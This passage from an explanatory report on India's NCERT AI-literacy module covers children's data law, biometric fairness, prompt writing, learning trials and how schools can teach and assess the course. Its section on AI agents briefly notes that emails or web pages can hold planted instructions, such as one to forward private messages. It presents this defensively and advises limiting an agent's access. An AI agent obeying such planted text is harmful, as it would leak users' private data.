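The rules also require a company to keep personal data and related logs for at least a year after using them. In the ministry's example, a customer buys an e-book and then deletes her account, but the seller must keep the order details for a year from the purchase.

### Parental consent and tracking

The DPDP Act defines a child as anyone under 18, an unusually high limit. *Scroll, swipe, shield*, from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, compares it with 13 to 16 in the European Union, depending on the country, and 13 in the United States. Almost all students in Classes 9 to 11 are children under the Act, while a Class 12 group may include both children and adults.

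Section 9 of the Act, which Indian Kanoon's *Section 9 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) reproduces, will give children three protections from May 2027:

- A company must get verifiable consent from a parent or guardian before it uses a child's personal data.
- It must not use the data in a way that is likely to harm the child's well-being.
- It must not track children, monitor their behaviour or direct targeted advertising at them.

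Suppose a 16-year-old wants to open an account with an AI tool after that date. She says that she is a child and names her mother as her parent. If her mother already has an account, the company can check any reliable details it holds of the mother's identity and age. Otherwise, her mother can supply details from an official identity document or a digital token linked to them. Her mother doesn't have to use a government identity service if the company already has reliable details, according to DPDP Wiki's *Rule 10*.

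The rule requires the company to check that the person claiming to be the parent is an identifiable adult, but it describes no check that this adult is the child's parent, so a 19-year-old cousin might pass. None of the ministry's four worked examples deals with a child who claims to be 18. Stricter checks would catch more false claims, but companies would have to collect identity details from many more people, including adults.

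Parental consent also leaves the decision with the parent, so even a 17-year-old who understands a privacy policy can't give valid consent alone. The government can lower the age limit for a particular company if it is satisfied that the company handles children's data safely. A company that breaks its duties to children can face a penalty of up to 2 billion rupees, according to PIB.

### Exemptions for schools

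Schools won't need parental consent to track students and monitor their behaviour for educational activities or safety, according to *FAQs on Children and PwD personal data* by DSCI, an Indian industry body for data protection. A company that runs a school bus may also track students' location during the journey. A wider exemption covers checking a child's location in real time to keep her safe.

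A teacher could therefore record which quiz questions each student gets wrong and use the results to plan the next lesson. Selling those results to an advertiser would fall outside the exemption. Schools must still obey the ban on uses likely to harm a child's well-being, because the exemptions cover only parental consent and tracking.

The legal position is less clear when a student downloads a learning app at home. A mathematics app that gives her harder questions after several correct answers has to monitor what she does. CUTS CCIER, a research centre at an Indian consumer organisation, warned that a complete ban on behavioural monitoring could seriously affect such adaptive learning platforms. The exemption addresses much of this concern when a school uses the app for its own teaching. But a company that sells directly to students may not qualify as an educational institution.

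CUTS CCIER also found the Act unclear about how far the advertising restrictions go. An app that shows a 15-year-old an advertisement for running shoes because she searched for them yesterday seems to break the Act. It is less clear whether the app could show the same advertisement to every user.

### The metro gate

In the unit's fairness scenario, a metro gate repeatedly rejects a person's face, according to Hindustan Times. Such a gate turns a camera picture into a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers from the traveller's registered photo. It opens if the similarity score is above a cut-off.

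The gate may reject a genuine traveller, or it may mistake one person for another and charge the wrong account. A higher cut-off prevents some mistaken matches but rejects more genuine travellers.

In this invented example, 50,000 registered travellers use the gates in one day, and the average hides a large difference between two groups:

| Group | Travellers | Share wrongly rejected | Number wrongly rejected |
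|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
| B | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| Both | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |

The operator could truthfully advertise that its gates accept 99% of genuine travellers. But group B makes up a fifth of the travellers and three fifths of the rejections, so its members are six times as likely to be stopped as other travellers.

Suppose engineers can either halve group A's rate to 0.25% or reduce group B's from 3% to 2%, but not both. Either change would prevent 100 rejections and bring the overall rate down to 0.8%, so the overall rate can't show which is fairer. People in group B would be 12 times as likely to be rejected as people in group A after the first change, but only four times as likely after the second.

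The averages also don't show whether the same people are rejected every day. If each attempt carried an independent 3% risk of rejection, only about 27 people in a million would be rejected three times in a row. A traveller whom the gate rejects every morning probably has a lasting problem that trying again won't do much to solve, such as an old registered photo, a camera set too high for her wheelchair, or a program trained on too few faces like hers.

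The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition programs for a 2019 report. Rates of mistaken matches often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of wrongful rejection usually differed by less than a factor of three. The sixfold gap in the example is therefore larger than most of the rejection gaps in the report. Some programs from China made few mistaken matches with East Asian faces, while many other programs made more with those faces than with European ones. This suggests that training pictures matter, as they do for the pen classifier in Unit 2. The best programs have become much more accurate since 2019, so a class shouldn't use these figures to describe a gate installed this year.

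An operator can also reduce the harm from an error by letting travellers tap a card or ask staff to open the gate. A rejection then delays a traveller by a few seconds, whereas she may miss her train if the face scan is the only way in.

### Aadhaar and other public systems

According to The Tribune, the module also gives favourable examples of Indian technology, including UPI's safety checks, the translation service Bhashini and the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to build national AI capacity. It describes Aadhaar's biometric authentication system as one of the largest in the world.

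As with the gate, students can ask whether any of these systems makes more mistakes with some people than with others. The IndiaAI Mission is a funding programme, so they would have to ask about the systems it pays for.

In an Aadhaar check, a person typically gives her number and places a finger on a scanner, and a central computer compares the print with the one on file. Many ration shops use this check before handing out subsidised food. The check can fail if old age or manual work has worn down a person's fingerprints, or if the internet connection is poor.

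Because the system is so large, even a low failure rate would affect many people. In a hypothetical 10 million fingerprint checks, wrongly rejecting 1% would mean 100,000 failures. Some early estimates of the failure rate were far higher. The government's Economic Survey for 2016-17 cited 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan and 6% in Gujarat.

In September 2023 the credit-rating company Moody's wrote that Aadhaar often led to people being denied services, and it questioned how reliable biometric checks were for manual labourers in hot, humid climates. The government called these claims baseless and said Moody's had cited no evidence. It added that people could also use face or iris scans and, for many services, a one-time password, and that workers in the national rural employment scheme didn't need a biometric check to receive their wages.

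These alternatives answer part of the criticism, though a one-time password is little use to someone without a working phone. A large randomised trial in Jharkhand by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar also provides stronger evidence than Moody's offered. They found that requiring biometric checks at ration shops did not, by itself, reduce the amount of food lost to corruption. People who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less in benefits. The trial took place several years ago in one state, so it doesn't show how often people lose food today.

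In October 2017 the central government told states not to refuse rations to eligible people whose biometric check had failed. A family's access to food can therefore depend on whether the shopkeeper knows this instruction and follows it.

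## Using AI as a helper

In Unit 5, students write prompts for their own tasks, improve them, and record what they had to correct in the results. Hindustan Times describes the module's example, a Class 10 student called Rohan (not the Rohan in the science notes above). He asks an AI tool for maths practice questions for a class his mother runs in their neighbourhood, but his first prompt doesn't get him what she needs.

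### Improving Rohan's prompt

Thousands of worksheets would satisfy the request "Give me 10 maths questions". The tool might return correct questions on multiplication, quadratic equations and percentages that don't suit the students. Rohan can narrow the choice by specifying the level, topic, format and purpose. In this invented version, his mother's students are in Class 7 and have just started comparing decimals.

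| Detail | What Rohan adds | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Level | "for Class 7 students" | The tool leaves out quadratic equations |
| Topic | "on comparing decimals" | All ten questions practise the same skill |
| Format | "Ask which of two numbers is larger. List the answers separately." | His mother can copy the questions onto a blackboard without the answers |
| Purpose | "to find out who thinks a longer decimal is always larger" | The tool has a reason to choose some pairs of numbers over others |

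The purpose matters most here, though it is easy to leave out. Some children read decimals as whole numbers and think 0.45 is larger than 0.6 because 45 is larger than 6. The question "0.6 or 0.45?" exposes this mistake, but "0.82 or 0.4?" doesn't, because a child who always picks the longer number gets it right. If all ten questions were like the second one, a child who had misunderstood decimals could get full marks.

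If all ten questions were like the first, a child who always picked the shorter number would get full marks, so Rohan should ask for five of each kind. A child who always picks the longer number will then get five right. A child who guesses will also get about five right, but has only one chance in 1,024 of giving the same ten answers. So his mother can learn more from which questions each child got wrong than from the total.

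Rohan needs to know some maths and something about the children to write this prompt. A formula for prompts can only remind him to include such details. NCERT's educational technology institute teaches a formula called RISE (role, instruction, specificity and evaluation). In its example, a teacher tells the tool to act as a Grade 6 science teacher and plan a 40-minute lesson on the water cycle, with objectives, an activity, a quiz and homework.

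Giving the tool a role may change the tone and layout of its answers, but "You are a maths teacher" doesn't include what these children find difficult. In the evaluation step, the user asks the AI to check or refine its answer, which can catch some mistakes. But the tool may miss its own error or replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so Rohan still has to work through the questions himself.

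### Recording corrections

Suppose Rohan's improved prompt produces ten questions and he finds three problems. One question asks whether 0.5 or 0.50 is larger, although they are equal. The answer list gives 0.35 as larger than 0.7. The questions are in English, but some of the children read Hindi more easily.

Rohan's entry in his Curious Notebook could give the original text, his correction and how he noticed the problem. It should also say whether a better prompt would have helped. He never mentioned Hindi, so he can fix that problem by adding it to the prompt. But nothing in his prompt caused the wrong answer about 0.35. If he treats every error as a fault in his wording, he may keep rewriting the prompt when he should be checking the answers.

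If he finds nothing to correct, he should write down what he checked. "I worked out all ten answers and they matched" is a more useful record than "It was fine", which could mean that he didn't check. For factual answers, he can use the five checks from Unit 3.

### The helper-stance

The module calls its preferred way of using AI a "helper-stance". According to Hindustan Times, this means students do the thinking and use the tool to improve their work.

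Many students already use AI for schoolwork. In its April slides for teachers, CBSE called generative tools for homework "increasingly common" and said students had very little awareness of how to use AI well. Business Today's *48% better in practice, 17% lower in tests* cites an Indian survey by the Central Square Foundation, in which 35% of children who used educational technology platforms also used generative AI for learning. Of these, 69% used it daily, or about 24% of all children on the platforms. Children who don't use the platforms may use AI much less.

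The Straits Times' *Ways to prompt AI to ensure learning is not lost* compares two prompts for solving 3x + 5 = 20, which illustrate the difference between getting help and handing over the work. In the first, the student asks for the solution, and the tool replies that x = 5 and shows the steps, which she can copy without knowing why they work.

With the second, she asks the tool to question her one step at a time instead of giving the answer. It might start with "What could you do to both sides to leave 3x on its own?" She has to decide to subtract 5, which gives 3x = 15, and then to divide by 3. To check whether she has learned the method, she can close the chatbot and solve 4x + 7 = 31. If she gets x = 6, she probably has.

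According to *Is your child using AI to think, or just to finish homework?*, a Hindustan Times article that promotes an AI competition, a child is more likely to learn if she tries a problem before asking AI for a hint. She then compares the tool's working with her own and looks for where they differ. If she saw the full solution first, she would have no working of her own to compare.

The Straits Times suggests a similar order for other subjects. For an essay, the student writes a rough draft and asks the tool to find the draft's weakest argument without rewriting anything. For science, she explains photosynthesis in her own words and asks what she has missed. For a topic such as climate policy, she reads one or two sources, writes down her view, and asks what she is oversimplifying.

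If a student asks an AI tool to find a weak argument in her essay, it will usually name one, even if the essay is good. She should decide whether the criticism is right before changing anything, or she will be leaving the decisions to the tool.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Rohan's task is a difficult case, because the AI writes all ten questions. This seems acceptable, since his aim is to give his mother a good worksheet and he has decided what it should test. But if his teacher had asked him to write ten questions to show that he understood decimals, using the same prompt would have replaced the work he was meant to do. Whether using AI leaves the thinking to the student depends on what the task is meant to teach.

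Translation raises the same difficulty. A student who writes a history essay in Tamil and uses AI to translate it into English has still done the history work herself, but if the essay were for an English lesson, the AI would have done the main part of the exercise.

Hints can also add up, so a student who asks for five hints on a five-step problem may never have chosen a step herself. A tool that outlines her essay has chosen her arguments and their order, which may have been the hardest part, even if the help looks small because she writes every sentence.

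Asking a student to explain the answer in her own words is a reasonable test of understanding, but she can easily pass it just after reading a clear explanation. Having her solve a similar problem the next day without the tool is a better test. Students also have to follow the teacher's rules. If a teacher has banned AI for an assignment, asking it for a hint breaks the rule even if the student learns from the hint.

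### Trials of AI and learning

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind of advice, which took place at a high school in Türkiye in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a test without books or devices.

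The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. One group used only textbooks and notes. Another also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. For each problem, the researchers also gave this version the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

The table compares both chatbot groups with the students who had only textbooks and notes. Business Today also reports the figures for the ordinary chatbot.

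| Group | Practice, with the chatbot | Test, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, not percentage points. If the textbook group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in both the practice and the test, the ordinary chatbot group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the test, and the group with hints about 68 and 30.

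Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, which helps explain why they did well while practising and badly in the test. They also didn't realise they had learned less. Rohan's classmates should therefore be cautious about writing "AI helped me understand this" in their notebooks before they have tried a problem without it.

The result supports the warning in the advice to use AI as a helper more than it supports the promise. Hints prevented most of the harm, but students who got them did no better in the test than students with a textbook. The trial also can't show how much of the difference between the two chatbots came from the hints, because the hint-giving chatbot had the correct solutions and the ordinary one answered correctly only about half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. That removes one disadvantage of the ordinary chatbot,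 but copying a correct answer still gives a student little practice.

Bastani and colleagues also built the restraint into the tool, whereas NCERT asks students to restrain themselves. A student who has told an ordinary chatbot to give only hints can type "Just tell me" at any time, and may well do so when homework is due the next morning. Many chatbots now offer a study mode that guides students through a problem, but students can usually turn it off. The trial didn't test whether a lesson on using AI well changes what students do at home.

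A more recent study suggests that the gap between homework and exam scores can last much longer than one lesson. According to Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* (2026), students who used AI for six months raised their average homework score by 18% across all subjects and cut the time they spent on each assignment from 64 minutes to 45. But in exams, they scored 20% below classmates who hadn't used AI.

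The 20% gap is close to the Turkish result, but it is weaker evidence that AI was the cause unless students were chosen at random to use it. Students who were already struggling, or who cared less about a subject, may have been more likely to use AI. If AI did cause the gap, part of the reason could be that students who used it spent 19 minutes less on each assignment, and so practised almost a third less.

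A trial at Harvard had the opposite result. Business Today reports that students learned significantly more, in less time, with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class, where they solve problems together instead of listening to a lecture. Gregory Kestin and colleagues ran the trial with 194 physics undergraduates. Each student studied one topic with the tutor and another in class, and took a test after each lesson.

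The design of the Harvard tutor partly explains why its results differed from those of Türkiye's ordinary chatbot. It took students through each problem one step at a time, and the researchers had given it worked solutions. The hint-giving chatbot in Türkiye had similar features but produced no gain in the test. It helped only with practice after a teacher had reviewed the topic, while the Harvard tutor taught the whole lesson and let students go at their own speed. The Harvard students were also undergraduates at a highly selective university, who may be better at learning alone than a typical 15-year-old, so a school shouldn't expect the same gain from giving Class 9 a chatbot.

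None of these studies covers Rohan's situation, where AI helps the person teaching. The closest evidence in Business Today comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which cites a nine-percentage-point rise in students' pass rates when less experienced tutors had AI support. His mother may benefit similarly if someone checks the worksheet, though the children still have to compare the decimals themselves.

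### Age limits

Students need to know whether they may open an account before they practise prompts at home. The main companies set different limits in their 2025 terms:

| Tool | Minimum age in India | Condition for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 13 | A parent or guardian must give permission |
| Gemini (Google), with a personal account | 13 | Users can manage their own account from 13 |
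| Claude (Anthropic) | 18 | Not allowed |

Companies change these terms, so a teacher should check the current ones before setting homework. A company that now lets a 14-year-old sign up alone will probably have to change that in India when the DPDP Act's rules on parental consent take effect in May 2027.

Most Class 9 students are 14 or 15. Under the 2025 terms, they could use Gemini, and ChatGPT with permission, but not Claude. A school can also provide accounts through Google's education service, and the school's administrator decides whether students can use Gemini.

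A student whose family shares a phone may be tempted to use a parent's account, but OpenAI's terms don't allow people to share accounts. The tool may also treat her as an adult and leave out protections meant for teenagers. It may use details from her parent's earlier chats in its replies to her, or details from her chats in its replies to her parent.

With a whole Class 9 group, the safest choice is for the teacher to type the students' prompts on a shared screen. Students don't need accounts, and those whose parents refuse permission can still take part. For homework, students could improve a prompt on paper and predict what each added detail will change.

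### Will students still need to write prompts?

Some of what students learn about prompts will become outdated quickly. Newer models are better at interpreting vague requests, and many respond with a question when important information is missing, so special phrases and fixed formulas make less difference. If Rohan types his first prompt into one of these models, it may reply by asking which class the questions are for.

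Someone would still have to tell a better model that several of his mother's students think 0.45 is larger than 0.6. Students will still need to decide what they want, explain the situation and judge the result. A teacher with little time should spend it on these skills rather than on making the class memorise what the letters in RISE stand for.

They become more important when AI tools can act. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, and with access to a user's accounts it can send emails, fill in forms or buy things. If a chatbot writes a bad worksheet, Rohan can correct it before anyone sees it. But if he tells an agent to "make a worksheet and send it to the parents", 30 families may receive the wrong answer about 0.35 before he has read it.

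His instructions to an agent therefore need limits as well as details. He could write, "Prepare the worksheet and a message to the parents, but don't send anything until I have approved both." Because an agent may misread a written instruction, he should also give it access only to the accounts it needs and, where he can, use the account's own settings to require approval. An email or web page can also contain text meant to mislead agents, such as an instruction to forward private messages. The agent can't forward his mother's messages if it has no access to her inbox.

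Ross (2026), in *What AI Management Skills Should K-12 Students Learn?*, argues that students should learn to set goals, limits and quality standards for AI, and to review what it produces. This is one educator's opinion, but it fits Unit 5, where Rohan does most of these things with his worksheet.

Ross also wants students to demonstrate their own understanding, but agents make this harder for schools to check. An agent with a student's school login could open an online quiz, answer every question and submit it without the student reading any of it. A well-written prompt would only make the agent better at this. Teachers who want to know whether a student can solve 3x + 5 = 20 will have to watch her do it or ask her to explain it.

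## How the 20 hours are taught and assessed

For the module's activities, schools can have students work alone or in pairs on a device, follow the teacher's demonstration on a shared screen, or do an "unplugged" activity with paper and discussion. NCERT wants to ensure "meaningful participation across diverse school contexts", according to The Indian Express' *NCERT AI module for Classes 9 to 12*. Many schools will need the paper version, and those that start this winter will also be short of time.

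### One activity in three versions

If each pair of students has a device for the Unit 2 pen classifier, they can watch the percentages change as they turn a pen in front of the camera. A class of 40 ends up with 20 classifiers, each with its own faults, so pairs can swap pens and compare results.

The class trains one classifier together on a shared screen. The teacher can stop before each result and ask students to predict it, which is harder when 20 pairs are working at different speeds. But only a few students handle the pens, and the rest may just watch. Letting each row choose the next picture to add would involve more students.

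Without a device, students can play the part of the program. CBSE's Class 6 handbook explains learning from examples with a page of labelled shapes, followed by new shapes that need labels. Pens are less suitable for this, because students already know what a pen is. Invented creatures work better. Suppose the teacher gives each group these four cards:

| Colour | Legs | Tail | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
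| Blue | 4 | Long | Zib |
| Blue | 4 | Short | Zib |
| Red | 2 | Long | Tok |
| Red | 2 | Short | Tok |

She then holds up a red creature with four legs. Groups that sorted by colour call it a tok, and groups that sorted by legs call it a zib. Both rules fit all four cards, so the students can't tell which is right. A fifth labelled card, showing a blue creature with two legs, would settle it.

The game fits into one period and lets students follow every step from examples to rule, which they can't do with an image classifier. In a study by Marx and colleagues, German students spent three hours with a computer-based tool but made no significant progress in understanding how a model works inside. Even a well-equipped class might therefore benefit from playing the card game first.

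Without a device, students miss seeing a program give a wrong answer with 95% confidence. Making a mistake with cards is less surprising than watching a machine call a pen an eraser. The teacher also has to explain that an image classifier's "rule" is a large set of numbers, unlike the students' own rules, which they can put into words.

The loss is small in Unit 4, where students can discuss consent or the metro gate on paper. It is largest in Unit 5, because students can improve a prompt on paper but can't find out whether it gets a better answer. Their teacher could try some of the class's prompts at home and bring printed replies to the next lesson.

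### Research on unplugged lessons

The most direct comparison comes from programming lessons for younger children. Felienne Hermans and Efthimia Aivaloglou (2017) taught 35 Dutch primary-school pupils for eight weeks. For the first four weeks, half had unplugged lessons and half used Scratch, a language in which children build programs by joining blocks on a screen. Both groups then used Scratch for the remaining four weeks.

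At the end, the two groups did equally well on programming concepts, but the children who had started on paper were more confident and used a wider range of blocks. With only 35 pupils, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It is a good argument for starting on paper, but every child spent at least a month on a computer, so it doesn't show what happens if students never move on to a device.

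Chen and colleagues' 2023 review of 49 studies found that unplugged activities generally improved school students' computational thinking. This suggests that paper lessons work, but it doesn't show whether they work as well as lessons on a computer. There is much less research on unplugged lessons about AI, and no large trial seems to have compared the two approaches for a course like NCERT's.

### Computers and internet in schools

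The latest official figures do not cover Classes 9 to 12 separately. The closest are in the Ministry of Education's *Functional Computer Labs and Internet in Government Schools* (2026), which cover government schools that teach Class 6 or above. The table adds newer figures for schools of all levels from PIB's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) and Anand's *Years after NEP spoke of digital literacy, 3 of 4 govt schools* (2026).

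| Schools | Session | Facility | Share of schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2025-26 | Computers | 69.9% |
| All | 2025-26 | Internet | 67.4% |
| Government | 2025-26 | Working desktop | 25.5% |
| Private, without government aid | 2025-26 | Working desktop | 63.2% |
| Government, with Class 6 or above | 2024-25 | Computer lab | 34% |
| Government, with Class 6 or above | 2024-25 | Internet | 66% |

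The 69.9% is much higher than either desktop figure, probably because it also counts laptops, tablets and other devices. For a class of 40, the share with a lab is more useful than the share with at least one computer. ThePrint reports a lower official figure for labs, 23%, which may come from an earlier year or a stricter count.

Secondary schools are probably better equipped than these averages suggest. The government has approved 20,456 more labs so that every working secondary and senior secondary school has one, according to a Parliament of India document. But 1,062 of the 4,205 labs approved for Kasturba Gandhi Balika Vidyalayas, government residential schools for disadvantaged girls, were not working, according to Careers360's *Over 1,000 KGBVs without functioning ICT labs*. More than 400 Kendriya Vidyalayas were also short of computers.

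Access to a lab varies widely between states. Among government schools with Class 6 or above, 99% have a lab in Punjab and 97% in Tamil Nadu, compared with 11% in Madhya Pradesh and 8% in Uttar Pradesh. Internet access is more common than labs in some states. In Andhra Pradesh, 30% of these schools have a lab and 99% have internet, and in Bihar the figures are 19% and 86%. A teacher in a school with internet but no lab could run the shared-screen version with a phone and a borrowed projector. ThePrint reports that 35% of government schools have a "smart classroom", which normally includes a large screen.

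All these numbers depend on what schools report. In its *Report on Unified District Information System for Education Plus* for 2023-24, the ministry said that schools upload the data voluntarily and that it accepts no responsibility for errors. A school's only working desktop may also be in the principal's office, where students may not be able to use it.

Lab time is limited even in schools with good labs. If a school has 12 sections in Classes 9 to 12 and each gets two lab periods a week, they would use 24 periods, half of a 48-period week. Students who take computer science also need the lab.

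### Fitting in 30 periods

CBSE's older Class 9 AI syllabus, in a copy of CBSE (2019), counts 112 hours as 168 periods, or 40 minutes per period. At that length, the module's 20 hours come to 30 periods, which take 30 weeks at one period a week or 15 weeks at two.

That older course was much longer mainly because it included 70 hours of Python programming. Its general introduction to AI took 12 hours.

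NCERT released the module on a Friday, so schools could have started no earlier than Monday 26 October. A school that started then has 18 weeks until 26 February, or about 16 teaching weeks after a week off for Diwali and another in winter. A school that starts on 7 December has about 11 teaching weeks. The table shows how many periods each school could teach by the end of February, assuming its annual examinations begin in March.

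| Periods a week | Start on 26 October | Start on 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 11 |
| 2 | 32 | 22 |
| 3 | All 30, with time to spare | 33 |

Even the first school would cover only about half the module at one period a week. At two periods a week, it would finish with one week to spare, which a sports day or a few days of fog could easily use up. A school that starts now needs three periods a week, and many will struggle to fit them in so late in the year.

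Class 11 is the most realistic place for the module this session. CBSE hasn't withdrawn it there, and these students have no board examination until next year, while Class 12 students will soon be revising for theirs. From April 2027, a school could comfortably teach the module over a full session at one period a week.

The 30 periods also include setup time. If a class spends five minutes of each period walking to the lab and logging in, it loses two and a half hours, or an eighth of the course. Double periods would halve that loss.

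A school could also teach the whole module in four five-hour days, perhaps after the annual examinations. This would be easy to timetable, but students would have little time to try the habits at home between lessons. The Bihar misinformation course, by contrast, lasted 14 weeks.

### The Curious Notebook

Students record their observations and reflections in the Curious Notebook. Hindustan Times mentions no marking scheme for it. CBSE's April circular left assessment to schools without setting marks, so a school that teaches the module would have to devise its own marking scheme.

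This invented entry is by a Class 11 student working on Unit 1, which uses music recommendations as one of its examples:

> **Monday.** My music app suggested four Punjabi songs. I never play Punjabi songs, but my cousin used my phone at a wedding on Saturday. I think the app learned from what the phone played and can't tell who was holding it. To test this, I will play only old film songs for three days. **Thursday.** Six of the first ten suggestions were film songs and one was Punjabi, so the suggestions did change. But Farah's app has the same Punjabi song, and she wasn't at the wedding. Maybe everyone is listening to it this week.

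A teacher could mark the entry out of 10 like this:

| What the teacher looks for | Marks available | Marks for this entry |
|---|---|---|
| A specific observation | 2 | 2 |
| A reason that fits the observation | 3 | 3 |
| A fair attempt to check the reason | 3 | 2 |
| Doubts and changes of mind | 2 | 2 |

The student loses a mark because she didn't write down how many songs the app suggested on Monday. Four Punjabi songs would be a big change from one in ten if the app suggested ten songs that day, but no change if it suggested 40. The scheme gives no marks for neatness or technical vocabulary, and a student who turns out to be wrong can still get full marks.

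Marking every notebook entry would take too long. At three minutes an entry, five entries from each of 40 students would take 10 hours, half as long as teaching the module. The teacher could instead mark two entries from each student closely, one the student chooses and one the teacher chooses, which would take four hours. Two teachers should also mark a few of the same notebooks separately to see whether they agree.

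### What a notebook can't show

A notebook can show how a student's thinking changed, which a single test can't show. For example, if a student wrote in November that chatbots look up their answers in a database and corrected herself in January, the teacher can see both entries. But the notebook favours students who write easily, and it can't show whether a student would check a claim without being asked.

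She could also paste the marking scheme into a chatbot and ask for an entry worth 9 out of 10, with one small mistake. The result would be much like the example above, including personal details such as a cousin and a wedding.

Software meant to detect AI writing is not a safe solution, particularly in India, where many students write in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. Detectors have changed since then, but a falsely accused student still has no easy way to prove that she wrote the entry.

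It would be better to have students write by hand in the last ten minutes of a lesson and then have the teacher talk to each of them about what they wrote. At two minutes per student, a class of 40 takes 80 minutes, or two of the 30 periods. Students who did the work can usually answer questions about it. For example, the teacher could ask the student above what her app would probably suggest if her grandmother borrowed the phone for a week.

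The school could add one unseen question. CBSE already uses "Think and apply" questions in Classes 3 to 8, which don't require a computer. For Class 11, the question might be: "A shopping app starts showing a student baby clothes after she buys one present. What has it probably learned from, and how could she find out?" This would test whether students can apply the idea from the music entry to a new case.

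### Training for teachers

Hindustan Times reports that NCERT's guidance encourages teachers to hold discussions and let students experiment and learn from mistakes, rather than rely only on lectures. Teaching this way takes more confidence than reading out a definition, because experiments don't always go to plan. If the class expects the classifier to fail on Karthik's pen and it recognises the pen, the teacher has to work out why with the students.

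CBSE has announced no training in how to teach the five units of NCERT's module. Its training theme for 2026-27 is "Computational Thinking and Understanding AI", and its April slides list one-day district and regional workshops, each worth six hours of a teacher's required training, and half-day talks worth three. CBSE planned these six months before the module came out, and the district workshops were to concentrate on the stages up to Class 8. The summer training that News On AIR reported was also for the Classes 3 to 8 curriculum. A Class 11 teacher could still learn something from a talk on the ethics of AI, which is one of the listed topics.

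NCERT's own, much larger plan is to train 60,000 "key resource persons", who will then train 6 million teachers across India, according to EdexLive. Each would train an average of 100 teachers, and the 6 million would be nearly 60% of the 10.3 million teachers in PIB's figures. More than 100 master trainers completed a five-day course in Delhi on 6 November.

This programme is about the revised curriculum and textbooks as a whole. The Delhi course included digital education, game-based learning and new progress cards, but EdexLive doesn't mention the AI module. Computational thinking may come up, because the national framework groups it with mathematics. The programme is unlikely to prepare teachers for a lesson on hallucinations or deepfakes.

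A closer match is "AI for Teachers", the teachers' course in the government's SOAR programme. It covers generative AI, ethics and cybersecurity and takes 45 hours, according to EdexLive's *Over 18,800 CBSE schools now offer AI as skill subject*. That is more than twice the time a teacher would spend teaching the module. CBSE has also trained more than 10,000 teachers since 2019 with companies such as Intel and IBM, or about one for every three of its roughly 30,000 schools. Those teachers could help colleagues with the module.

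### Measuring the module's effect

NCERT does not appear to have published any pilot or evaluation of the module, and news reports of its release mention none. Nobody has yet shown what students learn from these 20 hours, though the research on similar lessons gives some idea of what to expect.

A notebook mark can't fill that gap, because schools will mark differently and students have no notebook from before the course. Researchers would need a validated test, meaning one they have tried out on many students to check that the questions measure the same ability and suit the age group. Several exist for AI literacy:

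- Zhang, Perry and Lee developed the AI Literacy Concept Inventory for middle-school students in the United States.
- Chiu and colleagues developed a test for students in Grades 7 to 9.
- Hornberger, Bewersdorff and Nerdel developed one for university students in Germany.

Most Indian students in Classes 9 to 12 fall between these age groups. Researchers would have to translate a test, replace unfamiliar examples and try it out again in India. Using the adapted test would still be better than asking students to rate themselves. Jin and colleagues found that university students' scores on another test, about generative AI, predicted their performance on chatbot tasks better than their self-ratings did.

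Researchers could measure the habits NCERT cares about most, which a multiple-choice test would miss, by giving each student 20 chatbot answers, three of them false, and a way to look things up. They would record which answers the student checked and which she accepted, then repeat the exercise with new answers a few months later.

The fairest design would be a lottery among schools that want the module. Half would teach it from April 2027 and the other half would start a year later, and students in both groups would take the same tests in the first year. If students' scores were independent, researchers would need about 390 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, which is smaller than the gain in Bihar.

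But students at the same school tend to have similar scores, so 40 students from one school provide less information than 40 from different schools. If differences between schools accounted for 15% of the variation in scores, researchers testing 40 students per school would need 1 + (39 × 0.15), or almost seven, times as many students as they would if each came from a different school. That comes to about 5,400 students in 135 schools, a small number for NCERT to organise. With more schools, NCERT could also assign some to the unplugged activities and others to devices, and measure how much less students learn from the unplugged version.

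PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy in 2029, but it will not answer this question. Students will use tools such as web search, social media and generative AI in a simulated online environment, so the test should reflect their real habits better than a multiple-choice paper would. India has taken part in PISA only once, when students in Tamil Nadu and Himachal Pradesh sat a follow-up to the 2009 round.

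If India joins in 2029, the scores could show how Indian 15-year-olds compare with others, but couldn't separate the effect of a 20-hour module from everything else they had learned. The students who would take the test are about 13 now, and mostly in Class 7 or 8. Those in CBSE schools should have had up to two years of CBSE's new curriculum before Class 9, and perhaps a full AI subject afterwards.
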